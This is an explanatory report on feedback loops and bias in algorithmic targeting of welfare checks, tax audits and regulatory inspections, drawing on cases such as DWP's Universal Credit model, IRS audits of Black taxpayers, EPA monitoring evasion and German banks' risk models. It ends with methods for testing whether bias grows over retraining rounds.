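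Rotterdam's welfare model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021, had more of the conditions for a feedback loop. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, which came from 12,707 earlier investigations. The model was therefore trained on people the city had already chosen to investigate, which is the selective labels problem. The reporters wrote in 2023 that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch, among others. But they compared groups within one version of the model, so their test could not show whether the gaps grew from one version to the next.

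Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its model, Smart Check, before using it. The first version wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality, so the city reweighted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city abandoned the project, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. The bias had changed even though the model had not been retrained on the pilot's findings. Bias that changes over time is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other causes have been ruled out.

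### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests with a machine-learning model and sends high-risk ones to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct. A referral counts as correct if the employee refused the advance. A value of 1 means that a group did not differ from its comparison group.

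| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
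| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is based on only 0.1% of requests, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 is more informative. Suppose the model refers 1% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 and half of those referrals are correct. It then refers 2.8% of requests from people aged 55 to 65, but only 29% of those referrals are correct. Wrong referrals make up 0.5% of requests in the younger group and 2% in the older one, a fourfold difference.

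DWP considers a result good if both figures for a group are above 1 or both are below it. The model passes this test for couples because they are referred less often and their referrals are less often correct. But the test doesn't measure how far apart the two figures are, and for couples the gap is large. With the same invented starting rates, only 12% of couples' referrals would be correct, and wrong referrals would be almost one and a half times as common among couples as among single claimants.

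The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups. This could mean that fraud was more common among requests made in their name, and DWP notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. It could also mean that employees judged the two groups' evidence differently. Even if every decision was right, honest non-UK nationals faced more checks. When an employee approved a request, the median delay was only one day.

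It is unclear whether the model learns from its own referrals. DWP's technical record *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, gives the training target as the outcomes of past advances, but DWP withheld the description of the training data. According to the UK's National Audit Office, as reported in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the original model on past claimant data and fraud referrals. Retraining it on newer referrals would create a feedback loop.

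DWP also has a safeguard that could weaken such a loop. It sends employees a random sample of requests that the model scores as low-risk, without telling them the score or whether the model referred the request. According to the fairness assessment, DWP combines these with high-risk requests "in equal proportions", and the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the combined sample. That ratio couldn't exceed 2 if half the sample were high-risk requests, so DWP must have sampled the same fraction of each group or reweighted the results. Either method would let it estimate fraud among all requests. Adding these cases to the training data, properly weighted, could also correct errors that wouldn't show up in the model's own referrals, but the published documents don't establish that DWP does this.

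Confirmed fraud is also scarce. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years employees rejected about 7,000 requests for advances that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. A random sample would contain few frauds unless it was large, and fewer still in each age or nationality group.

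There is some evidence of bias from more than one date. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis, which DWP released to the legal charity Public Law Project, found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* lists disabled people among those the system disadvantaged. Yet in the 2025 assessment, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred. DWP cautions that reported illness is not the same as disability, so these results can't be treated as a trend.

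DWP could not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Comparing the same measurements before and after retraining should show whether this worked. The place to look for that comparison is the effectiveness assessment listed in Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a letter dated July 2026 and published that September. In August 2026, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights closed its inquiry into possible nationality discrimination with no further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

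DWP is now testing a model on a larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic, such as age or race. DWP replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). An auditor should therefore ask about reviews and payment checks as well as investigations, since any of them can produce labels for training the next model.

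### Audits of Black taxpayers in the United States

The US evidence is stronger because the IRS audits some people at random. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't record race or use it to select people for audit.

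The researchers first estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and small neighbourhood. They then calculated the audit rate in two ways. The first counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one:

estimated Black audit rate = sum of (b × Y) / sum of b

Here b is the probability of being Black, and Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. This method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. It probably understates the gap because it mixes some members of each group into the other.

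The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against b and compares the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1, which gives a gap of 1.34 points. The method overstates the gap if people with names and addresses more common among Black Americans are audited more often whatever their actual race, for example because they tend to have lower incomes.

To check that the true gap lay between the two estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both estimates erred in the expected directions. Results from six other states were similar.

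### What the IRS chose to look for

Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers with low or moderate incomes. The IRS audited 1.45% of them, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in the researchers' main calculation. About 70% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. These shares depend on the method of calculation.

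Ordinary audits could not show whether Black claimants owed more unpaid tax, because the IRS had chosen whom to audit. The researchers therefore used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. These are unusually thorough and show how much tax people in each group fail to report. The researchers combined the two kinds of audit with Bayes' rule:

audit rate at a given amount of unpaid tax = (share of audited people who owe that amount × overall audit rate) / share of all people who owe that amount

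They applied this separately to each racial group. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, and 10% of those it audits owe more than $5,000. If random audits show that 5% of the whole group owe that much, then the IRS audits 4% of the people in the group who owe that much (10% × 2% / 5%). Without random audits, the 5% would be unknown. The researchers found that Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants who owed similar amounts.

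Much of the explanation was the kind of error the IRS wanted its audits to find. Its main programme for EITC claimants looked for overclaimed credits and gave less attention to other unpaid tax. Suppose one person hides business income, and so receives $2,000 in credits they shouldn't and leaves $6,000 in tax unpaid. Another claims $4,000 for a child who doesn't meet the rules. A system that ranks people by overclaimed credits places the second person higher, although the first owes twice as much in total.

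The random audits showed that the claimants with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately non-Black and often had business income. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the complicated rules about which children count. In simulations, a system that selected returns for overclaimed credits audited Black claimants more often than others. One that selected returns for the largest total unpaid tax audited them less often and found more money, although each audit cost more because business income is harder to check by mail.

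The choice of objective doesn't fully explain the gap, which was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. The researchers suggest that the available data may predict errors less well for Black claimants. IRS confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing the details of the real model.

None of this requires a feedback loop, because an agency that looks for the same kind of error every year can produce the same gap every year even if its model never learns from its own audits. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, with no sign of growth over that period. A loop is still possible, because one with a gain below 1 could have reached its final level before 2010.

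After an earlier version of the study appeared in January 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. In September 2023 he announced that the agency would substantially cut mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits and change how it selects returns. Cutting audits alone would reduce the burden without making selection more equal. If both groups' rates fell by half, the gap would shrink from 0.81 to about 0.4 percentage points, but Black taxpayers would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

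## Regulation: when firms can predict what will be checked

A tax office can misjudge a group it rarely audits even if nobody in that group changes their behaviour. Regulated firms often do change their behaviour, because they deal with the same inspectorate for years and learn what attracts its attention. Suppose a targeting model sends inspectors mainly to large factories with past violations. Managers of small factories notice that inspectors rarely come and stop maintaining their filters, or a company moves its most polluting work to a small site. Because inspectors seldom visit small factories, they record few violations there, and the next model rates those factories as even safer.

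This loop combines selective labels with the adversarial variant of the individual loop, in which behaviour really changes. A published timetable, or a rule of thumb that firms can guess, can have the same effect as a model.

### The cost of complying and the chance of a visit

A firm that cares only about money complies if:

cost of compliance < chance of a visit × fine

Suppose the fine is $50,000 and inspectors notice every violation at the sites they visit. A firm that expects a 10% chance of a visit this year faces an expected fine of $5,000, so it will comply if compliance costs $3,000 but not if it costs $7,000. If the firm learns that its risk score is low and its real chance of a visit is 2%, the expected fine drops to $1,000 and it will no longer spend even $3,000.

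Suppose an inspectorate oversees 1,000 firms, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and can make 100 visits a year. Compliance costs in each group are spread evenly from zero to $10,000. The firms know how many visits their group gets, and inspectors choose at random within each group.

| Visits to A and B | Expected fine in A and B | Firms breaking the rule in A and B | Violations found in A and B |
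|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $5,000 and $5,000 | 250 and 250 | 25 and 25 |
| 90 and 10 | $9,000 and $1,000 | 50 and 450 | 9 and 9 |
| 100 and 0 | $10,000 and $0 | 0 and 500 | 0 and 0 |

Half of all firms break the rule under every plan, but inspectors record fewer violations as the agency concentrates its visits on one group. With 90 visits to group A and 10 to group B, inspectors find nine violations in each group, even though group B has nine times as many offenders. A model that counts unvisited firms as compliant would rate the groups as equally safe. Violations per visit would reveal the difference, at 10% in group A and 90% in group B, but this rate can't be calculated for group B once its visits stop.

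Real firms also worry about their reputation, and many obey rules they could safely break. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't predict how many firms will act on it.

### Three reasons a clean record can be wrong

Suppose a regulator lists 50 warehouses as low fire risks, but they have twice as many fires as expected. There are three possible explanations:

- **Evasion.** Managers clear the fire exits before visits they can predict and block them again afterwards.
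- **Firms' own models.** The regulator relies on risk scores that the warehouses calculate themselves, and their software underestimates the danger.
- **Lack of data.** Inspectors have rarely visited warehouses of this kind, so nobody knew about the danger.

The regulator's records look the same in each case, but other evidence can help distinguish the cases. If firms are evading the rules only while they are monitored, an independent measurement should differ between monitored and unmonitored times. If the firms' models are at fault, their predictions will fall short of what happens. Errors that grow with the money a firm saves suggest that self-interest plays a part, though not necessarily deceit. Errors that come only from a lack of data should not depend on what the firm gains or on whether it knew the schedule.

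### Air quality on days when nobody measures it

The clearest evidence of evasion comes from air monitoring on a fixed timetable. The EPA uses ground monitors to judge whether US counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. To save money, it lets many sites measure only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013.

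Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Sites that took measurements every day had no such gap. At sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure.

The gap was larger than average when more was at stake. It exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual limit, and disappeared where pollution had recently been well below it. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter permits, more frequent inspections and larger fines, so artificially low readings could also weaken later enforcement, although Zou did not measure this effect.

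Local governments probably played a part, since they see forecasts and recent readings that factories usually lack. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. After monitors closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and changed little on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut back for a day without making up for it later, which left EPA with an unrepresentative sample.

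The monitoring days were not chosen using a predictive model. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs of evasion at some of these sites too.

Evasion can also look like missing data. If a local government deliberately shut off an air-quality monitor, the gap in the federal data would look like any other. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether monitors stopped working when local governments expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City, which had aroused suspicion by stopping during a traffic jam in 2013, took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the study found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The alerts are based on local governments' own forecasts, so these governments may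 have used their predictions to decide which readings the regulator would see.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

In bank regulation, the supervised firm can make the prediction itself. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, banks could use their own models to work out how much capital they needed. A model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. The bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight, so a €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% requires €4. A lower estimate of the chance of default therefore reduces the capital the bank needs.

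*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks, out of 1,603, that chose this approach. Supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others whose models still awaited approval. Banks reported estimates for both groups of loans, and the table compares these estimates for 2008 to 2012.

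| Average | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight | 49% | 59% (what the formula would have given) |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower risk weights defaulted more often. In a 2015 version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the estimates used for regulation underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The error appeared every year, in both the downturn and the recovery.

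Different kinds of borrowers could explain these averages, so the researchers also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. If a manufacturer borrows from two banks, one with an approved model for such loans and one still awaiting approval, the banks' estimates of its chance of default should be similar. But on average, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

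The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported. Loans under approved models had rates about 0.9 percentage points higher than other loans, and their rates were also higher than those on other loans to the same firm in the same year. If the banks had believed their estimates, they would have expected fewer defaults on the loans under approved models, and competition should have lowered the rates. Supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not compare them.

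This evidence is indirect. The researchers could infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts for only a small share of the loans. A bank can also charge more where it has little competition, but weak competition would not easily explain why the estimates were furthest off where the banks had most to gain. Under the capital formula, lowering an estimate slightly reduces required capital most when the borrower already looks safe. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm.

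Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates did not fall significantly when existing loans moved to the new system. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, possibly because banks had become less willing to record unfavourable impressions of new borrowers.

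Another explanation is that banks understate risk unintentionally. Suppose three banks estimate a borrower's risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms, wins the loan and reports 1%. Reported risk is then too low even though the three estimates are right on average. The researchers can't rule out this effect, known as the winner's curse, but a bank that was merely too optimistic should also have charged too little for the loan.

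Supervisors had trouble seeing the pattern because they assessed each model separately. Suppose a model predicts one default among 1,000 loans and three occur. Even if the model were correct, three or more defaults would occur about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence against it. The error becomes obvious only when someone combines the loans of many banks.

The low estimates also affected later lending. Banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to borrowers with low estimated risk. The models underestimated defaults most for these borrowers, so the banks took on more of the loans they were misjudging. The banks had to check approved models against actual defaults every year, which should have weakened the loop, but the models still underestimated defaults when the data ended in 2012.

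### What targeting achieves

Choosing every inspection at random would keep firms from predicting them, but an experiment in India suggests that it would also waste many visits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues report in the 2014 working paper that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

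The regulator's officials normally make the most visits to the plants they expect to be dirtiest. Half of all plants get less than one visit a year, while the worst may get ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the visits officials choose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. The officials chose plants using their own judgement, without a predictive model, and had poor information about pollution.

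The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has even less capacity for its task. It oversees about 8 million workplaces and, with state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces but assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

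The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other ways of choosing workplaces would have prevented. A visit to the most dangerous workplace doesn't always prevent the most injuries. Suppose one site is likely to have 30 injuries and a visit would prevent one of them, while another is likely to have 15 and a visit would prevent four. Ranking workplaces by the injuries a visit would prevent could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Ranking them by expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

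OSHA did not use either ranking in the programme, though the researchers argue in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* for using machine learning. Their estimates are based on how employers responded to the existing programme, so they can't show how employers would respond once they learned a new formula. If the formula relied on injuries that employers report themselves, reporting fewer would be an easy way to avoid an inspection.

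### A model for restaurants and a formula for tax audits

Chicago built a predictive model to decide which restaurants its health inspectors should visit first, so that they would find critical violations, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, sooner. In a two-month test described in Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015), inspectors made 1,637 visits in their usual order and found critical violations at 258 restaurants, 141 of them (55%) in the first month. In the model's order, they would have reached 178 (69%) in the first month. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, they would have found violations seven days earlier on average.

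*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), an independent review, describes these results as a simulation. The simulation rearranges past visits, which assumes that a restaurant would have had the same violation a few weeks earlier or later. It can't show how owners would behave if they knew their place in the queue.

The design limits one kind of feedback. The model is meant to change the order of routine visits but not their frequency, so the city still learns about restaurants with low scores. The city also trained the model only on routine inspections. Complaints can reflect customers' prejudices, and researchers elsewhere found that people were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

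But the labels depend heavily on which inspector visits. Some Chicago inspectors cite critical violations in less than 3% of their inspections and others in more than 40%, and the model gives priority to restaurants whose inspectors cite often. This can distort the ranking even if no restaurant tries to evade the model, and more visits by the same inspectors would not correct the distortion.

In Senegal, tax inspectors selected audits better than a risk score did. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors select half of the country's annual audit programme and used a transparent risk score to select the other half. The score-selected audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' audits and detected 89% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that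 a machine-learning model would have improved detection only moderately.

The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain because versions of the study report different results. Another version by Bachas and colleagues reports 47% less evasion instead of 89%. In 2021, Bachas and colleagues found equal rates of evasion in both halves, but inspectors collected more in fines because they chose larger firms. An abstract by Brockmeyer reports that both methods detected similar amounts, and that the score's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a simple score can fail to beat experienced staff than it is of the size of the difference.

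Officials do not have this advantage in every task. In *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), algorithms valued properties in Senegal's capital more accurately and more fairly than officials did, measured against valuations by real estate assessors. Inspectors' knowledge of local firms may have mattered more in the audits because tax auditors look for income that someone has tried to hide, while a building is in plain view.

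### When to target and when to be unpredictable

The number of violations found per visit is a poor measure of how well either approach works. In the compliance example, inspectors found 50 violations under the plan with equal visits and none under the most concentrated plan, although the number of offenders was the same.

The case for targeting is stronger when some firms do much more harm than others. Suppose a violation in group A does ten times as much harm as one in group B. If each group B violation counts as one unit of harm, equal visits leave 2,750 units and visiting only group A leaves 500. The Indian regulator faces this kind of choice because a few plants pollute far more than the rest.

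Zou's results support keeping the timing of visits secret, which an agency can do while still targeting them. A plant that knows the dates of its ten visits a year can run its filters on those days only, whereas one that can't predict the dates has a reason to run them every day.

How firms would respond to knowing their risk scores is less clear, because none of these studies followed a predictive model through the whole loop, from firms learning that they were low-risk to a retrained model rating them as safer still. Scores are harder to discover than published dates, but a manager whose firm hasn't been inspected for ten years can make a good guess that it is rated low-risk.

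How thinly an agency can spread its visits depends on the fine and the cost of complying. In the earlier example, with 1,000 firms, 100 visits and a $50,000 fine, suppose compliance instead costs each firm $4,000. If the agency spreads its visits equally, the expected fine is $5,000 and all 1,000 firms comply, whereas only 500 comply if it visits only group A. If compliance costs $8,000, no firms comply under equal visits, but 500 still comply when the agency concentrates on group A.

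The second case may help explain the weak result in India. Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimate that the costs of regulation fall largely on extreme polluters, and that an average inspection in the group with extra random visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection. Doubling a plant's chance of a visit has little effect if the visit is unlikely to cost it much. Where penalties are large enough to matter, even a small chance of a random visit gives low-risk firms a reason to comply. This is one argument for mixing random visits with targeted ones.

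## How to test whether bias is growing

Random visits also give an inspectorate labels that don't depend on its targeting model. Without such labels it is hard to tell whether a gap between groups is growing. A test for amplification has four steps:

1. Fix the gap to track and the groups to compare.
2. Obtain labels that don't depend on the model's decisions.
3. Measure the gap over several rounds of retraining.
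4. Compare the result with what would have happened without the loop.

A single measurement can't show whether bias is growing. If a bank refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 4% in another, the eight-point gap is evidence of bias, but it could have been three points a year ago, or eight, or fifteen.

### Fixing the gap

The tester should write down the measure of bias before seeing any results, including how long to wait for an outcome and whether to report a difference or a ratio. If wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 6% in one group and from 5% to 2% in the other, the difference shrinks from five percentage points to four, but the ratio rises from two to three. A tester who picks the measure afterwards can therefore report that bias is either growing or shrinking.

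Some measures change even when the model and the population stay the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates a lender whose model predicts which applicants will become homeowners. In both groups, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of owning a home without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. The lender at first approves 30% of these low-income applicants. If the model predicts that no low-income applicant will become a homeowner, it is right about 55% of the time in each group.

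Loan officers then use the predictions to help the group with lower incomes. If they approve 90% of that group's low-income applicants, most of these people buy homes, and the model's prediction is right for only 24% of them, while it is still right for 55% in the other group. The model has become unfair by this measure, but the gap opened because one group received more help.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend testing predictions against a counterfactual outcome, which is what would happen under one fixed decision, such as no loan. In their example, the chance of that outcome stays at 30% in both groups however many loans the lender makes. The tester has to estimate the outcome for people who did get a loan, because nobody can observe what would have happened without one. For wrongful refusals, the matching outcome is whether an applicant would repay a loan on standard terms. A lender can observe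 this by accepting some applicants at random on those terms.

### Getting labels that don't depend on the model

In a random approval sample like Monedo's, the tester takes everyone who repaid and counts how many the model would have refused. An inspectorate can do the same with random audits by counting the violators its model would not have selected. The inspectors shouldn't know the model's scores, and the institution should keep some of these cases out of the training data so that it can test new models on them.

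Testing only on accepted applicants can hide a gap between groups. A common fairness measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of creditworthy people that a lender accepts in each group. Among accepted applicants, this share is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that for two other measures as well, a zero gap among accepted applicants doesn't guarantee a zero gap among all applicants.

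Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's estimates creates a different error. Their analysis implies that, for each group:

measured repayment rate = true repayment rate + refusal rate × overestimate for refused applicants

The next table applies this to two rounds of invented lending data, in which the lender's estimates are correct for group A but too high for refused members of group B. Such overestimates are likely if the model learned from accepted borrowers and refused applicants are riskier than their features suggest.

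| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's true repayment rate | 80% | 80% |
| Group B's true repayment rate | 70% | 65% |
| True gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| Share of group B refused | 20% | 40% |
| Overestimate for refused members of group B | 20 points | 30 points |
| Group B's measured repayment rate | 74% | 77% |
| Measured gap | 6 points | 3 points |

The true gap grows by 50% while the measured gap shrinks by 50%. An algorithm designed to minimise the measured gap may learn to produce this result, because refusing more people whose repayment it overestimates reduces that gap.

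Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a credit market in which an applicant's score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. Three fairness algorithms that measured fairness only among accepted applicants ended with true gaps between groups of 0.30 to 0.41 in the share of creditworthy people accepted. An algorithm designed only to maximize profit had a gap of 0.38. Their own method estimates the missing outcomes and accepts some riskier applicants to keep those estimates reliable. It reduced the gap to 0.03, close to the 0.05 of an algorithm given every outcome, but earned about 60% less than the profit-maximizing algorithm. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reduced the gap in pass rates below 0.12.

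The most misleading labels come from an earlier version of the model under test. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of 40 image classifiers, each on its predecessor's labels. One chain classified digits by whether they were five or higher, and the digits came in two colours that stood for two groups of people. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points along the chain, and the gap between the groups' error rates rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the gap was zero. Feedzai's experiment with account applications had a similar weakness, because its validation labels included earlier models' wrong flags.

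### Measuring over several rounds

Random samples are expensive, and small ones can't detect slow growth in bias. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 15% in another, and after retraining the second figure rises to 17%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting this growth, the bank needs a new random sample each round with about 8,800 people who repay in each group. Monedo's whole random sample had 1,967 applicants. If the gap reaches 15 points after several rounds, about 400 people who repay in each group are enough.

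A bank that has kept its old models can get more from the same data by running old and new versions on the same people. Suppose it has random samples from 2024 and 2026 and finds these gaps in wrongful refusals:

| | Applicants from 2024 | Applicants from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 5 points | 7 points |
| 2026 model | 8 points | 10 points |

The change in applicants adds two points under either model, and the change of model adds three points in either year. Real figures rarely add up so neatly. These results don't yet identify a loop, because the new model may be worse due to a badly chosen feature, and the applicants may have changed because of a recession or the bank's earlier refusals.

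Whether the gap levels off depends on how its growth changes from round to round. Under the simple gain model, each increase in the gap is k times the previous one, where k is the gain. If the gap measures 2, 3.8 and 5.4 points in three rounds, the gain is about 0.9 and the gap will eventually level off. If sampling error turns the third figure into 5.9, the estimated gain becomes 1.2, which implies growth without limit. Three rounds are enough to raise concern but usually too few to forecast where the gap will end.

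Results for broad groups can also hide the people most affected. For example, older applicants as a whole may see no change while those with short credit histories fare much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a statistical test that searches for subgroups whose predictions have deteriorated far more than average. This is useful when nobody knew in advance which subgroup to track.

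### Comparing with a system that has no loop

For the model loop, the bank can run the comparison entirely on its own computers. In each round, it trains its usual model on the loans it granted and a second model, with the same features and method, on its random sample. If the gap grows only in the usual model, the selection of training data is the likely cause. The second model should have as many training cases as the first, because a small training set can itself produce a gap.

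Comparing two models won't reveal a loop that changes people. If refusals have discouraged one group from applying, both models face the same reduced pool of applicants. The institution needs places where the loop has not yet operated, and it can get them by introducing the model in some randomly chosen offices first and in the others later. Suppose the gap between groups grows from four points to nine in the first offices and from four to seven in those still waiting. Changes that affect every office, such as a recession, account for three points of the growth in the first offices, and the model accounts for the other two.

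The offices must also keep their training data separate. If all the offices share one model, the early offices' decisions will shape the predictions that the later offices receive. The comparison ends when the last office adopts the model, so a six-month rollout is too short to measure a loop that takes years.

Where people make the final decision, comparing strict decision-makers with lenient ones can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. Strict officers approve 60 of every 100 applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default. Lenient officers approve 80, and 8% default. The strict officers' 60 borrowers include 3 defaults and the lenient officers' 80 include 6.4, so the 20 extra borrowers account for 3.4 defaults, a rate of 17%. The calculation assumes that lenient officers approve everyone a strict officer would. It gives no information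 about applicants whom every officer refuses.

A simulation lets the tester switch the loop off and rerun history, but somebody has to decide how the simulated people react.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples in every round | The true gap and whether it is growing | Whether the loop caused the growth | Accepting or inspecting some cases by lot |
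| Staggered rollout | How much the model adds to the gap | Effects slower than the rollout | Many offices with separate data, in random order |
| Decision-makers of different leniency | Outcomes in borderline cases | Outcomes of people whom everyone refuses | Cases assigned by chance |
| Simulation | Whether a loop could widen the gap | Whether it does so in practice | Realistic assumptions about people's reactions |

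The designs work best together, because a staggered rollout with random samples in every office would measure the true gap and show how much of its growth came from the model.

### Separating the model's effect from outside drift

Many institutions can't stagger a rollout because the model is already in use everywhere. They can still monitor drift, a change in the data the model receives. Some drift has outside causes, such as an aging population. Some is caused by the model itself, and Fybish and Susnjak call this performative drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the model is rarely the only cause in realistic settings, and represents the data as a mixture of the model's effects and outside ones.

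Standard drift monitors compare new data with old and raise an alarm when the difference is large, but they don't identify the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that no single metric could identify the type of drift, and that changes that look statistically similar can need different responses. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the cause may also be faulty data processing. For example, if applicants' incomes seem to drop by a twelfth overnight, a supplier may have changed how it calculates annual pay. A tester should rule out such faults before looking for a feedback loop.

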